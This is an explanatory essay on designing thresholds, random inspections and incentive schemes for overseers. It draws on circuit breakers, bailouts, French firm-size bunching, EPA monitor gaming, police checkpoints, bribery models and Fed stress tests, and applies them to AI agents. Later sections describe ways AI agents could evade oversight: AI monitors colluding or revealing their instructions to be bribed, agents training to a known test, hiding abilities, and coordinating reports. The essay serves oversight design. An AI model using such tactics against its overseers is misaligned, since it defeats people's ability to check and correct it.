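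Suppose the optimists think a share is worth 110, the pessimists think it is worth 90, and the optimists have 80 per cent of the wealth. The price is then 106. If the market is about to close, an optimist who has borrowed won't be able to sell if bad news arrives during the closure, and so might be unable to repay. The optimists therefore sell until they owe nothing. The pessimists have to buy these shares, and will pay only 90. The price at the moment of closing reflects only the pessimists' view, however little of the wealth they have.

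Investors foresee this drop, so the optimists start to reduce their borrowing while the trigger is still some way off. Their selling lowers the price, which makes the halt more likely and so gives them more reason to sell. Surprisingly, the halt does more damage when there are fewer pessimists. If pessimists had only 5 per cent of the wealth, the price would start at 109 and have further to fall.

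Fear of being stuck is enough to make investors in this model rush, whereas bank depositors run because they fear what other depositors will do. An overseer therefore can't rule out a rush just by checking that its agents have no reason to coordinate. Chen and colleagues also warn that price records from before the circuit breaker existed will understate how often it will trigger, because the rule itself brings prices closer to the threshold. A threshold chosen from such records is likely to be too tight.

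In the model, circuit breakers still reduce the number of days with very large price falls, although they make medium-sized falls more common. The model also leaves out most of the reasons for having them, such as giving investors time to find out what is going on.

### How strong the magnet is

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, tests the model on American share prices. As Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the study used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger. As the market got closer to a trigger, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and people traded more.

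Prices often swing more after a steep fall even without a circuit breaker, so it helps to compare markets with and without one. Jian and colleagues compared China's market under its circuit breaker with an earlier period in which the index moved far enough to have set off the rule. While the rule was in force, sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a trigger. In the earlier period, they were no more likely near where the trigger would have been. But ordinary volatility did not rise near the trigger, and neither did the chance that the next price change would be downward. The rule lasted only four trading days, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

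Researchers disagree about whether the triggers for the American trading halts of March 2020 pulled prices towards them. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the trigger. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group notes that the index fell further after each halt, to between 8 and 12.2 per cent below the previous close, and never reached the second trigger at 13 per cent. It concludes that neither the first nor the second trigger pulled prices towards it, but draws no conclusion about the one at 20 per cent, which would close the market for the day.

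These four days are a poor test of the first trigger. On three of them the index reached it within six minutes of the opening, after futures had fallen to their overnight limit, so investors had hardly any time to rush to sell. On the other day, 18 March, the market slid towards the trigger over a couple of hours.

The best evidence against a magnet effect comes from Europe. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 short interruptions on two large trading venues and found that trading slowed as prices approached the trigger. This need not contradict the Chinese experience, because investors have much more reason to get out before a halt that lasts until the next day than before one that lasts a few minutes. In a short halt they have little to lose and can expect to trade again at a sensible price. Some European venues publish their thresholds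 and others don't, but the interruptions seem to work equally well either way, perhaps because traders can estimate the thresholds from past trades.

Findings on what happens after a pause are just as divided. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, found that single-stock pauses on Nasdaq increased volatility afterwards, but Kasahara and Yamada, in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found that such pauses reduced it in Tokyo.

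All of this evidence comes from markets where people and fairly simple programs trade. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that halts have contained the volatility caused by high-speed trading, but think that more capable AI may avoid them by trading in several markets at once. An agent that can sell a closely related asset elsewhere has less reason to rush to sell before a halt, but it would then move the selling into a market that the halt doesn't cover.

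### Rescues that come only when many fail

In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, Farhi and Tirole (2012) consider agents that want intervention. In their model, a central bank can't easily rescue one bank at a time. Its main tool is cutting interest rates, which helps every borrower but distorts the rest of the economy, so a cut is worth making only if enough banks are in trouble.

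In an invented example, each of ten firms can earn a safe 5 or take a bet that earns 8 in good times and loses 12 in bad times, which come one year in five. All the bets lose at the same time. A firm that fails also does 6 of damage to outsiders. The overseer can prevent the failures by covering all the losses, but this does a further 30 of harm to the economy, however many firms it saves. Five failures would do exactly 30 of damage to outsiders, so the overseer steps in only if more than five firms are failing.

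The bet is worth 4 on average without a rescue, which is less than the 5 from the safe option, but 6.4 with one. Whether a firm can expect a rescue depends on the other firms.

| Other firms that take the bet | Average value of the bet | Value of the safe choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 to 9 | 6.4 | 5 |

If the others are careful, a firm that gambles will fail alone and get nothing, so it is careful too. If at least five others gamble, it does better to gamble too. Both outcomes are equilibria, as they were for the ten depositors. But here the rescue policy creates the coordination game, because if the overseer never rescued anybody, being careful would be best whatever the others did.

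When all ten firms gamble, together they earn 14 more on average than if they were all careful, and the public pays 30. Each firm also has to make the same bet as the others, because a different bet might fail in a year when no other firm needs help. These firms therefore prefer to fail at the same time as the others, whereas the banks in Nosal and Ordoñez's model tried to be safer than their rivals to avoid failing first.

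Cao and Illing, in *Money in Equilibrium of Banking*, also find that feedback between a central bank's policy and banks' investments can leave an economy stuck in a worse equilibrium. Real cases are harder to identify. The Federal Reserve supported prime money market funds in both 2008 and 2020, when they were all in trouble at once. But regulations limit what these funds may hold, so they would have similar investments even if their managers had never considered a rescue.

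Secrecy does little to prevent this, since the banks in Farhi and Tirole's model predict the rescue even though the central bank never announces a rule. Publishing the rule could still make matters worse by showing firms exactly how many of them have to fail to trigger a rescue, and a public list of each firm's investments would help them choose the same ones.

### Firms that stop at 49 employees

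French firms can control whether they trigger many duties under labour law, because those duties begin when a firm has 50 employees. They include a works council with wider powers, profit sharing and a formal plan for larger layoffs. France has far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49, a pattern economists call *bunching*.

Suppose the duties that begin at 50 employees cost a firm 20,000 euros a year, and each extra employee adds 5,000 to profit. A firm that would have grown to 52 makes more by stopping at 49, since the three extra people would bring in only 15,000. A firm that could grow to 60 still gains by doing so. The missing firms should therefore be those that would have been just above the threshold, and their number can be used to estimate how much the duties cost.

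Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) applied this idea to data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*. They estimate that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP if wages adjust as slowly as they do in France, and 1.3 per cent if wages can fall freely. The bunching is plain in the data, but the figures for the whole economy depend heavily on the model.

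Some firms may be under-reporting their workforce rather than limiting it. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French Companies Under-Report Their Workforce at 49 Employees to Get Around the Law?*, found signs that firms with 50 or more people report fewer. An overseer that sees agents clustering just below a line should find out whether they really keep their behaviour below it or only change the figure they report, because the rule limits the harm only in the first case.

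### Changing the response or the trigger

Much of the trouble in these cases comes from thresholds at which a tiny change in the measured figure brings a large response. A response that starts small and grows works well against bunching. If the French duties cost 1,000 euros for each employee from the fiftieth to the sixty-ninth, a firm would still gain 4,000 euros from every extra person and would keep growing. Since 2020 France has instead delayed some of its duties until a firm has had at least 50 employees for five consecutive years, but dropping to 49 for one year restarts the count.

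A graded penalty works less well against a rush to withdraw. Suppose a money market fund charged a withdrawal fee of 0.1 per cent for every percentage point its liquid assets fell below 40 per cent. An investor who expected them to fall from 35 to 30 per cent would save 0.5 per cent by leaving now, still far more than the 0.01 per cent lost by moving the money elsewhere for two weeks. No single threshold would set off a rush, but investors would start to leave earlier.

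With circuit breakers, the spacing and length of the steps seem to matter more than their number. China had two steps, but they were close together and the second closed the market for the day. Vereckey reports that Hui Chen recommends wider thresholds for normally volatile markets and thinks regulators should look for signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on the price alone. Such signs are harder to write into an automatic rule, and an overseer that judged them case by case would give up some of the certainty that makes a published response useful.

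Grading can even make collective moral hazard worse. If the overseer in the example covered a tenth of each firm's loss for every firm that failed, five failures would lead it to cover half of each firm's loss, and the bet would be worth 5.2. Under the original rule, the overseer would have let those five firms fail.

Another reply is to ensure that agents gain nothing by exploiting the rule. Money market investors rush to withdraw because those who leave first pass the cost on to those who stay. The SEC's 2023 rules therefore require institutional prime funds to charge a fee when withdrawals exceed 5 per cent of assets in a day, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. The fee is based on what it would cost the fund to sell a slice of its holdings, so the investors who leave that day bear that cost. Investors don't know the day's total when they decide to withdraw, which makes it harder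 to leave while withdrawals are still just below the threshold. But those who leave the day before pay nothing. Li and colleagues describe an older proposal that would address this by delaying the withdrawal of a small part of each investor's recent balance, so that nobody could take out all their money ahead of the others.

In the example with ten firms, a rescue stops being attractive if each firm still bears more than 7 of its loss of 12. The firms would need to set that money aside beforehand, because an overseer can't collect from a firm that has nothing left. An interest rate cut also reaches everybody, so a central bank that relies on one has to limit banks' risks before the crisis. A trading halt can hardly take anything back from people who have already sold. The overseer can only reduce the harm to those caught in the halt, for instance by keeping it short.

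An overseer can also choose a trigger that no single agent can move. The MWCB Working Group prefers the S&P 500 index to any one traded product, because a temporary imbalance of orders can distort the price of one product much more easily than an index of 500 shares. The money market rule was weak in this respect, because a client who owned a tenth of a fund with 36 per cent in liquid assets could push the fund past the threshold by withdrawing. The French trigger is the firm's own size, so this solution isn't available there.

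But a broad trigger does not protect against many participants acting together. The Chinese index covered 300 companies and about 70 per cent of the market's value, and investors still drove it through both triggers twice. In the example with ten firms, no firm can cause a rescue alone, which is why they all make the same bet. An overseer of AI agents may also find it hard to decide what counts as one agent. A thousand copies of the same model, each with a small account, could receive the same signal and sell in the same second, and together they might move an index that none could move alone.

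## Random checks, hidden tests and private incentives

Agents can stay just under a published threshold or rush to act before it is reached. They can't do this with random checks, even if the overseer publishes how likely a check is, as long as nobody learns where the next one will fall until it is too late to react. Game theorists have studied this arrangement since the 1960s in *inspection games*, where an inspector who can't check everything faces somebody who would gain from an undetected violation.

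### One check and two sites

In an invented example, an overseer can check one of two sites each day, and an agent can commit a violation at either site or behave at both. An unseen violation earns the agent 4 at site A and 2 at site B. If the overseer catches the violation, the agent loses 6.

The overseer announces that it will check A with 60 per cent probability and B with 40 per cent. Each morning it picks the site at random using these odds and tells no one the result. A violation at A has a 40 per cent chance of earning the agent 4 and a 60 per cent chance of losing it 6, an average loss of 2. At B the average loss is 1.2. So the agent complies at both sites, although one is always unchecked.

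| What the overseer does | What the agent expects from A | What the agent expects from B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the odds, hides the draw | −2 | −1.2 | No violation |
| Publishes each day's site | 4 when the check is at B | 2 when the check is at A | A violation every day |
| Hides the odds; the agent believes 20% for A and 80% for B | 2 | −4.4 | Violations at A |

If the overseer publishes its schedule, it makes the same number of checks but deters nothing, because the agent goes to whichever site is unchecked that day. The agent then earns 2.8 on average.

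Hiding the odds can also backfire. The agent in the last row violates at A because it wrongly thinks the overseer rarely goes there. Disclosing the true odds would have been better for both sides, since the agent loses 2 on average and four in ten violations succeed.

Secrecy does no harm if the agent guesses the odds well. A violation at A is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a check there is above 40 per cent, and one at B once the chance is above 25 per cent. An agent that put the chance for A anywhere between 40 and 75 per cent would therefore commit neither violation. But the two thresholds add up to only 65 per cent, so an overseer that published its odds could skip the check on about a third of days. An overseer that kept them secret would need those extra checks to allow for agents' wrong guesses.

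An overseer with too few checks has less reason to be open. If it could check only every other day, it couldn't reach both limits, and an agent told the true odds could work out which site was worth the risk. The overseer would then do better if agents overestimated how often it checked.

### Why an inspector has to commit

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a small game that separates the value of announcing the probabilities of the leader's actions from the value of hiding which action is drawn. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

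| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader always gets 1 more from playing up than down, so without a commitment the leader plays up, the follower plays left, and each gets 1. If the leader commits to playing down, the follower plays right and the leader gets 2. The leader does even better by committing to a coin toss weighted very slightly towards down. The follower still plays right, and the leader gets almost 2.5 on average. But if the follower sees how the coin lands before moving, it plays left after up and right after down, and the leader's average drops to 1.5.

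Game theorists call such a set of odds a *mixed strategy*. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that a leader in a two-player game who commits to a mixed strategy can expect a payoff at least as high as in equilibrium without the commitment.

In an inspection game, the overseer may gain from committing to a rate of checks, even if it doesn't check more often. Suppose that, at site A alone, the overseer loses 1 for each check and 10 for each unseen violation. If it can't commit, neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because an overseer that expected good behaviour would skip the check, and an agent that expected no check would commit the violation. In the only equilibrium, the overseer checks 40 per cent of the time, the agent violates 10 per cent of the time, and the overseer loses an average of 1 a day. If the overseer commits to checking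 just over 40 per cent of the time, the agent behaves and the overseer's average loss falls to about 0.4 a day.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a version of this problem in which the inspector announces the odds of an inspection and sticks to them. At the critical odds, the inspected side does equally well whether it complies or cheats. In equilibrium it still complies, because otherwise the inspector could secure compliance by raising the odds slightly.

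The commitment to random checks is hard to keep for the same reason as the commitment to halt agents. Once agents behave, every check looks like a waste of money, and an overseer that keeps its draws secret can stop checking without anyone noticing. To keep agents from suspecting this, the overseer could give an auditor a sealed list of draws in advance, to be opened when the period ends. Agents could then confirm the odds without learning any draw in time to use it.

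But committing first isn't always best. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus Flexibility*, compare an enforcer that commits with one that adjusts after seeing how much rule-breaking there is. Which does better depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. If agents know that a visible rise in violations will bring more checks, they may hold back even if the overseer never announces the odds of a check. Waiting to adjust doesn't help against violations that the overseer can't see until it checks.

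Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that a computer can quickly find the right odds when the overseer knows what the agent wants. For each action the agent could take, the computer finds the best odds that would lead the agent to choose it, then picks the best of the results. Conitzer and Sandholm also showed that the problem becomes much harder with many types of agent that the overseer can't tell apart. If some agents in the two-site example gained 12 at B instead of 2, the overseer would need odds above 67 per cent there, as well as 40 per cent at A. One check a day couldn't provide both, so the overseer would have to decide which violations to let through.

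### Air monitors on a public calendar

The United States monitors some air pollution on a published schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in the air and penalises counties that exceed them. Many monitoring sites sample the air only once every six days, which costs about half as much as daily sampling. At the end of each year, the EPA publishes the sampling dates for the next year.

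Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that were monitored one day in six between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days and did not differ among the five unmonitored days.

The sampling calendar is the likely cause of the gap. Few other things in nature or business follow a six-day cycle, and sites that sampled every day had no such gap. It was also absent at more than 800 sites that mostly used the same calendar but tracked pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 sites on the six-day schedule closed, the gap of about 2.1 per cent around them disappeared.

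The gap averaged only 1.6 per cent, but it was over 7 per cent when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. There was no gap when the level had been far below the limit. If monitored days were always 7 per cent cleaner, a county whose air averaged 15.5 would record about 14.4 and appear to meet the limit.

Individual factories had little reason to coordinate this, since the EPA judges the whole county. Local governments had more reason to, because they could lose federal money for roads. They can also issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that they were 10 per cent more likely to start on a monitored day. The increase would account for only about 100 warnings, so it can explain just a small part of the gap. But it shows that the body responsible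 for meeting a standard may help to game the check.

The monitoring calendar doesn't seem to have made the air dirtier on unmonitored days. After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and hardly changed on the rest. But the calendar did lead the EPA to mistake unusually clean days for typical ones. Random dates would correct that error, but they might not reduce pollution. A county that could no longer rely on occasional clean days might cut pollution all week, or it might decide that this was too expensive and stop trying.

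More frequent checks also reduced the gaming. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was under 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs of a gap at some of them.

### Checkpoints that moved

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Drivers had no calendar of checkpoints and had to find out for themselves where the police would be. The experiment covered 223 police stations, some of which set up no extra checkpoints and served as a control group. Drink-driving checks had been almost unknown. Surveyors visited control stations on 925 nights and saw a police checkpoint on seven of them.

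Each police chief named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations, chosen at random, always put their checkpoint on the best road, while others moved it among the three on random days. The researchers also varied the number of weekly checkpoints from one to three and the length of the campaign from one month to three. All checks took place between 7 and 10 p.m.

During the campaign and the 90 days after it, night-time accidents fell by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent across all stations with checkpoints. Most of this came from the stations that moved their checkpoints, where accidents fell by 35 per cent and deaths by 36 per cent. Both fell much less at stations with a fixed checkpoint. The difference between the two groups is statistically clear for accidents but not for deaths.

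Surveyors at the checkpoints also recorded how many drunk drivers the police caught. The number caught each night fell as police checked more often at fixed checkpoints, but not at moving ones. Drivers had apparently learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints, even though nobody had published their locations. If an overseer always checks at the same place or time, people will eventually find out, even if the overseer meant to keep it secret.

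In the week after the campaign, the police held a last check on the second-best road in every area. They caught 32 per cent fewer drunk drivers than in the control areas where the checkpoints had been fixed, and 63 per cent fewer where they had moved. If fixed checkpoints had simply pushed drunk drivers off the best road, the police should have caught more of them on the second-best one. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met the police on one road became nervous about the others.

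The experiment did not test whether publishing the odds would help, because drivers in every group had to guess them. The researchers had considered announcing the campaign in some places but couldn't be sure every driver would hear of it. Instead, they used the results to estimate what drivers believed and simulated other campaigns. Given those beliefs, the best campaign would have lasted 100 days, long enough to convince drivers that the police were checking all the roads. If drivers had known the true intensity and length from the start, 20 days would have been best, with 90 per cent of checkpoints on the favourite road.

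This large saving from accurate beliefs is consistent with the two-site example, but it depends on a model of how drivers learn. AI agents may learn far faster, since thousands of copies could pool what they have seen. They would then spot a fixed checkpoint almost at once, and might not need a long campaign to teach them the odds of being checked.

### When to say what a test will cover

An overseer may test an AI agent for dangerous behaviour before deploying it, but it can usually test for only some of the behaviours that concern it. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear asked when schools should announce exam content and when police should announce where they will catch speeders. The answer depends on how strong the incentives to comply are. Secrecy is better if the risk of a check would make people comply everywhere. If the risk is too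 small for that, announcing the checks at least gets people to comply where they will take place.

Suppose there are ten dangerous behaviours and the overseer will test for two of them. A developer loses 10 for each tested behaviour that it hasn't fixed. If the test is hidden, each behaviour has a 20 per cent chance of being tested, so the developer loses 2 on average for each one it leaves unfixed. It will fix all ten if each fix costs 1, and none if each fix costs 3.

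| What the overseer publishes | Average loss from leaving a listed behaviour unfixed | Fixed if each fix costs 1 | Fixed if each fix costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it will test two of the ten | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| A shortlist of six, from which it will draw two | 3.33 | 6 | 6 |
| The two that it will test | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The shortlist is a useful compromise when the overseer doesn't know what a fix costs. As with the odds in the two-site example, the overseer publishes enough to create a strong incentive but hides which items it will draw. Developers have no incentive to fix the four behaviours left off the list, so the overseer would want the worst behaviours on it. The overseer should publish the topics but not the questions, because a developer that knew the questions could train its agent to answer them without fixing the behaviours.

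Hiding how much each task counts can also stop an agent from putting all its effort into the easiest ones. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer studied this in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, the agent knows which of two tasks is easier for it, and the overseer doesn't. If the agent is unsure how much each task will count, it balances its effort better but bears more risk.

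Random checks rely on an agent's aversion to risk to make it divide its effort between tasks. Suppose an agent has ten hours and earns 1.2 points an hour on the easier task and 1 point an hour on the harder one. If both tasks count, it spends all ten hours on the easier one. If a coin toss afterwards decides which task counts, a cautious agent that values points by their square root will spend about 5.5 hours on the easier task and 4.5 on the harder one. But an agent that cares only about its average score will still spend all ten hours on the easier task, which earns 6 points on average, against 5.5 for an even split.

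Developers commonly train AI agents to maximise average reward, so a hidden weighting might not restrain them as it would a cautious employee. The overseer in this example could do better with a public rule that counts only whichever task earned fewer points. An agent, cautious or not, would then spend about 4.5 hours on the easier task and 5.5 on the harder one.

### What a hidden score does to honest people

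People who don't want to cheat also respond to scoring rules, but they can respond sensibly only if they know the rules. Suppose a payment company wants to accept customers with a true score of at least 60. Anyone can add up to 10 points by sending extra documents, so the company sets its pass mark at 70.

If the company publishes the pass mark of 70, a customer with a score of 65 sends the documents and gets in, while a customer with 55 can't reach 70, so the company accepts exactly the people it wanted. If it hides the mark, a customer with 65 who thinks the mark is 60 won't send anything and will fail, and another who thinks it is 80 will give up. But a fraud ring with hundreds of accounts can compare its results and work out roughly where the mark is.

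In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as how much higher the error rate is under a hidden rule than under a published one, when people try to learn the hidden rule from examples. They give conditions under which this price is positive, which means that even an institution that cares only about accuracy does better by publishing.

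The result holds only if the institution has allowed for people's reactions. If the payment company had set the mark at 60 and then published it, everyone at 50 or above would have got in. An overseer that designed a rule in secret may therefore have to tighten it before publishing it. Banks have made a related complaint that they had to plan their capital without fully seeing the models used in the Federal Reserve's stress tests.

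### Bribing a monitor whose price nobody knows

Secrecy has a clearer advantage when agents try to corrupt their monitors. Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang show why in *Making Corruption Harder* (2018). In their model, a criminal can bribe an investigator to destroy evidence. To set the bribe, the criminal must know what the investigator stands to lose, and the authority can make this hard to know by randomly varying investigators' pay.

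In a simple version with made-up numbers, a violation earns an agent 7, and the agent loses 10 if the monitor reports it. The monitor receives a bonus, which it forfeits if it suppresses evidence. If everyone knows the bonus is 5, the agent commits the violation, pays the monitor slightly more than 5 to suppress the evidence, and keeps nearly 2. The overseer has to raise the bonus to 7 to make the violation unprofitable.

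Now the overseer gives each monitor a secret bonus, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. The agent's best offer is 5, which half of the monitors will refuse. The agent pays 5 half of the time and loses 10 otherwise, an average of 7.5, which is more than the violation is worth. The overseer has stopped the bribery with an average bonus of 5 instead of 7. By choosing the odds more carefully, it could lower the average to about 3.4, with three monitors in ten receiving no bonus.

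As with the two sites, the overseer can publish the whole lottery and hide only each monitor's result. The agent has no reason to believe a monitor that reveals its bonus, because every monitor would claim a high one to get a bigger bribe. But this protection fails if monitors can prove their bonuses. An AI monitor that could show its instructions to the agent might do so, and the two could then agree on a bribe.

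### Why a good equilibrium isn't enough

Overseers often check only whether good behaviour is an equilibrium. The ten depositors also had a good equilibrium, but they could still run on the bank. Monitors face the same problem when each one's work matters more if the others also work.

Suppose two AI monitors guard a system, and working carefully lowers each one's payoff by 1. They always stop an attack if both are careful, 60 per cent of the time if one is, and 40 per cent of the time if neither is. Each gets a bonus if they stop it. If a monitor expects the other to be careful, its own care raises the chance of stopping the attack by 40 percentage points, so a bonus of 2.5 is enough to make care worthwhile. If it expects the other to be careless, its care adds only 20 points, so the bonus has to be 5. With a bonus of slightly more than 2.5 each, there is one equilibrium in which both are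 careful and another in which both are careless.

The overseer can remove the careless equilibrium by publicly promising 5 to one monitor and 2.5 to the other, for a total of 7.5. The better-paid monitor is then careful whatever the other does, and the other is careful because it knows this. Marina Halac, Elliot Lipnowski and Daniel Rappoport show in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (2021) that private contracts can remove that equilibrium for less if they leave each worker unsure of its place in this order.

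For example, suppose the overseer picks two neighbouring numbers from a long list and randomly sends each monitor a letter with one of them. The promised bonus is 5 in letter 1 and slightly more than 3.33 in every other letter. A monitor with letter 1 is careful whatever the other does. A monitor with letter 2 knows the other is equally likely to have letter 1 or 3, so there is at least an even chance that the other is careful. Its own care then adds at least 30 points on average, so the smaller bonus is enough to make it careful too. A monitor with letter 3 can apply the same reasoning to letter 2, and so on down the list. Letter 1 hardly ever comes up, so the overseer pays about 6.67 in total.

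The monitors can know everything about this scheme except each other's letters. If they compare letters, they will usually find that neither has letter 1, and the careless equilibrium will return. An overseer that relies on private contracts therefore has to stop its monitors from talking to each other, which may be difficult if they are copies of the same model running on the same machines.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how to reward AI agents whose goals and abilities the designer doesn't know. The designer commits to rewards that depend on agents' reports about themselves, which can be anything from interview answers to test scores. Agents can hide an ability but can't fake one. The rewards are meant to get agents to report honestly and then follow the designer's recommendations.

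Even with one agent, what the designer can learn depends on how ability is related to goals. If more capable agents have goals closer to the designer's, the designer can give them more freedom, and they have no reason to hide what they can do. If more capable agents have goals further from the designer's, the designer would like to restrict them, but they would then pretend to be less capable. In that case, the designer's best option in the model is to offer every agent the same permissions, and testing doesn't help.

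With several agents, the designer can compare their reports. In one example, two agents each see a high or low signal. Half of the time both see a high signal, and the human wants both to act. The other half of the time one sees high and the other sees low, and the human wants neither to act. The agents always prefer to act, but the rewards cancel this preference and rule out any action that doesn't fit the reports. This leaves a score for each report, shown here multiplied by nine to avoid fractions.

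| An agent reports | If the other reports high | If the other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 1 |
| Low | 9 | −9 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent does best by being honest too. An agent that saw a high signal thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other did too, so it gets 5 on average by reporting high and 3 by reporting low. An agent that saw a low signal knows that the other saw a high one, so it gets 9 by reporting low and 7 by reporting high. When both agents are honest, the human gets the right action every time.

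But the scores allow other equilibria, which the paper does not discuss. If one agent always reports low and the other always reports high, neither gains by switching, because the first would get 7 instead of 9 and the second −9 instead of 1. In this equilibrium, the reports contain no information, the agents never act, and the human gets the right result only half the time. In another, both agents ignore their signals and report low with probability 1/6. Each then earns 6 on average, the same as with honesty, so the agents have no reason of their own to prefer the honest equilibrium.

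The agents could get even more by colluding. If both always report high, they get 7 each. This isn't an equilibrium of a single round, because either could switch to low and get 9. But two agents that meet repeatedly could punish each other for switching, and copies of the same model might expect each other to make the same choice.

Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They require only that the behaviour they want be one equilibrium, and leave to future work the stricter requirement that it be the only one, which they note could deter collusion. One of their designs does have a single equilibrium. It links the rewards of two agents biased in opposite directions, so that the gap between their actions reveals how biased they are and the rewards can correct for it. If one agent wants to overshoot the right action by 0.5 and the other wants to undershoot it by 0.5, suitable rewards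 can bring each to within 0.05 of it. But the designer has to know exactly how the two biases are related, and the method no longer reaches the ideal result if they can vary independently.

A random check can make honesty the only equilibrium in the scoring example, although this calculation also goes beyond the paper. Suppose that after one report in ten, the overseer reads the agent's logs, learns which signal it saw, and deducts 25 points if it lied. The average penalty for a lie is then 2.5 points. An agent that saw a high signal can never gain more than 2 points by lying, so it tells the truth. An agent that saw a low signal knows that the other agent saw a high one and will report it truthfully, so it tells the truth too.

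The overseer needs a larger penalty to stop the agents from agreeing to report high every time. Each agent has to lie only a quarter of the time to keep the agreement, so a penalty of 25 would still leave them with about 6.4 each, more than the 6 they get for honesty. The penalty has to be above 40 to make the agreement worse for them than honesty. The overseer can publish the penalty and the one-in-ten odds of a check, but not which reports it will check.

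## The dispute over publishing the Federal Reserve's stress test models

An overseer that tests agents usually needs a model to turn its observations into a score, and it can publish or hide that model too. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, kept most of its models for testing banks secret until October 2025, when it published them and asked for comments. Few regulators have argued so openly about whether to show firms how a rule works, and one of the Fed's governors thinks publishing the models was a mistake that the Fed can't undo.

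### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is what its owners would have left after the bank had paid all its debts, so it is the cushion that absorbs losses. A stress test estimates how much of it the bank would lose in a severe recession. The Fed tests banks with at least $100 billion in assets, in four steps:

1. It writes a scenario, an imaginary recession with figures for unemployment, house prices, share prices and so on.
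2. It takes each bank's loans, securities and other business as they stood on a fixed date.
3. Its models estimate the bank's losses and income in the scenario.
4. It works out how far the bank's capital would fall at the lowest point.

The fall in capital, plus a year of planned dividends, becomes the bank's *stress capital buffer*, which can't be below 2.5 per cent. Suppose a bank's capital would fall from 12 to 9 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and it plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent. Its buffer is 3.5 per cent. Every bank also needs a minimum of 4.5 per cent, so this one has to hold 8 per cent. The largest banks have a surcharge on top. A bank that falls below its requirement faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses.

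Banks knew all of this before 2025. They also saw the scenario every February, but the Fed tested the portfolios they had held at the end of December, so they couldn't rearrange them in time. However, they couldn't see most of step 3. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the Fed described its models only broadly until 2018. From 2019 it explained certain equations and key variables and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios, but it didn't reveal the models in full. The automatic response was therefore public, but most of the detector's workings were secret.

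### What banks do with a model they can read

Suppose the Fed's model predicts that two kinds of loan would each lose 4 per cent in a recession. The prediction is right for one kind, but the other would lose 9 per cent and pays more interest. A bank that doesn't know about the error might hold half of each and would lose 6.5 per cent. If the bank could read the model, it would have a reason to hold only the riskier kind. Its capital requirement would stay the same, but its loss in a recession would rise to 9 per cent.

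In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) weigh this kind of gaming against a drawback of secrecy. Banks that can't see the model may avoid loans that would benefit society because they fear failing the test.

An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how the better choice between publishing and secrecy can change. A bank is considering a new kind of loan. There is a 70% chance that the loans are good, and the bank knows whether they are. Good loans earn the bank 5 and are worth 5 to society. Bad loans earn the bank 3, because other people bear most of the losses, and society loses 10. The regulator can't tell good loans from bad, and its model is equally likely to pass or fail either kind. If the loans fail the test, the bank can't make them and society loses 1.

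If the regulator publishes the model, the bank makes the loans whenever they would pass the test, even if they are bad. If the regulator keeps the model secret, the bank has an even chance of failing the test, so it makes the loans only if they would earn more than it would lose by failing.

| Bank's loss from failing | Loans it tries under a secret model | Average value to society, secret | Average value to society, published |
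|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Good and bad | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Only good | 1.40 | 0.25 |
| 6 | None | 0 | 0.25 |

Secrecy does better in the middle row because the bank fears failing enough to avoid the bad loans but not the good ones. In a 2018 draft, Leitner and Williams similarly found that if failing a bank is costly to society, then under some conditions secrecy is the worse policy when the bank's own loss from failing is very high or very low. They also found that a regulator that is uncertain enough about the banks should not keep its model secret. In the example, if the bank's loss from failing could be anything between 0 and 10, secrecy would be worth only about 0.2 on average, slightly less than publishing.

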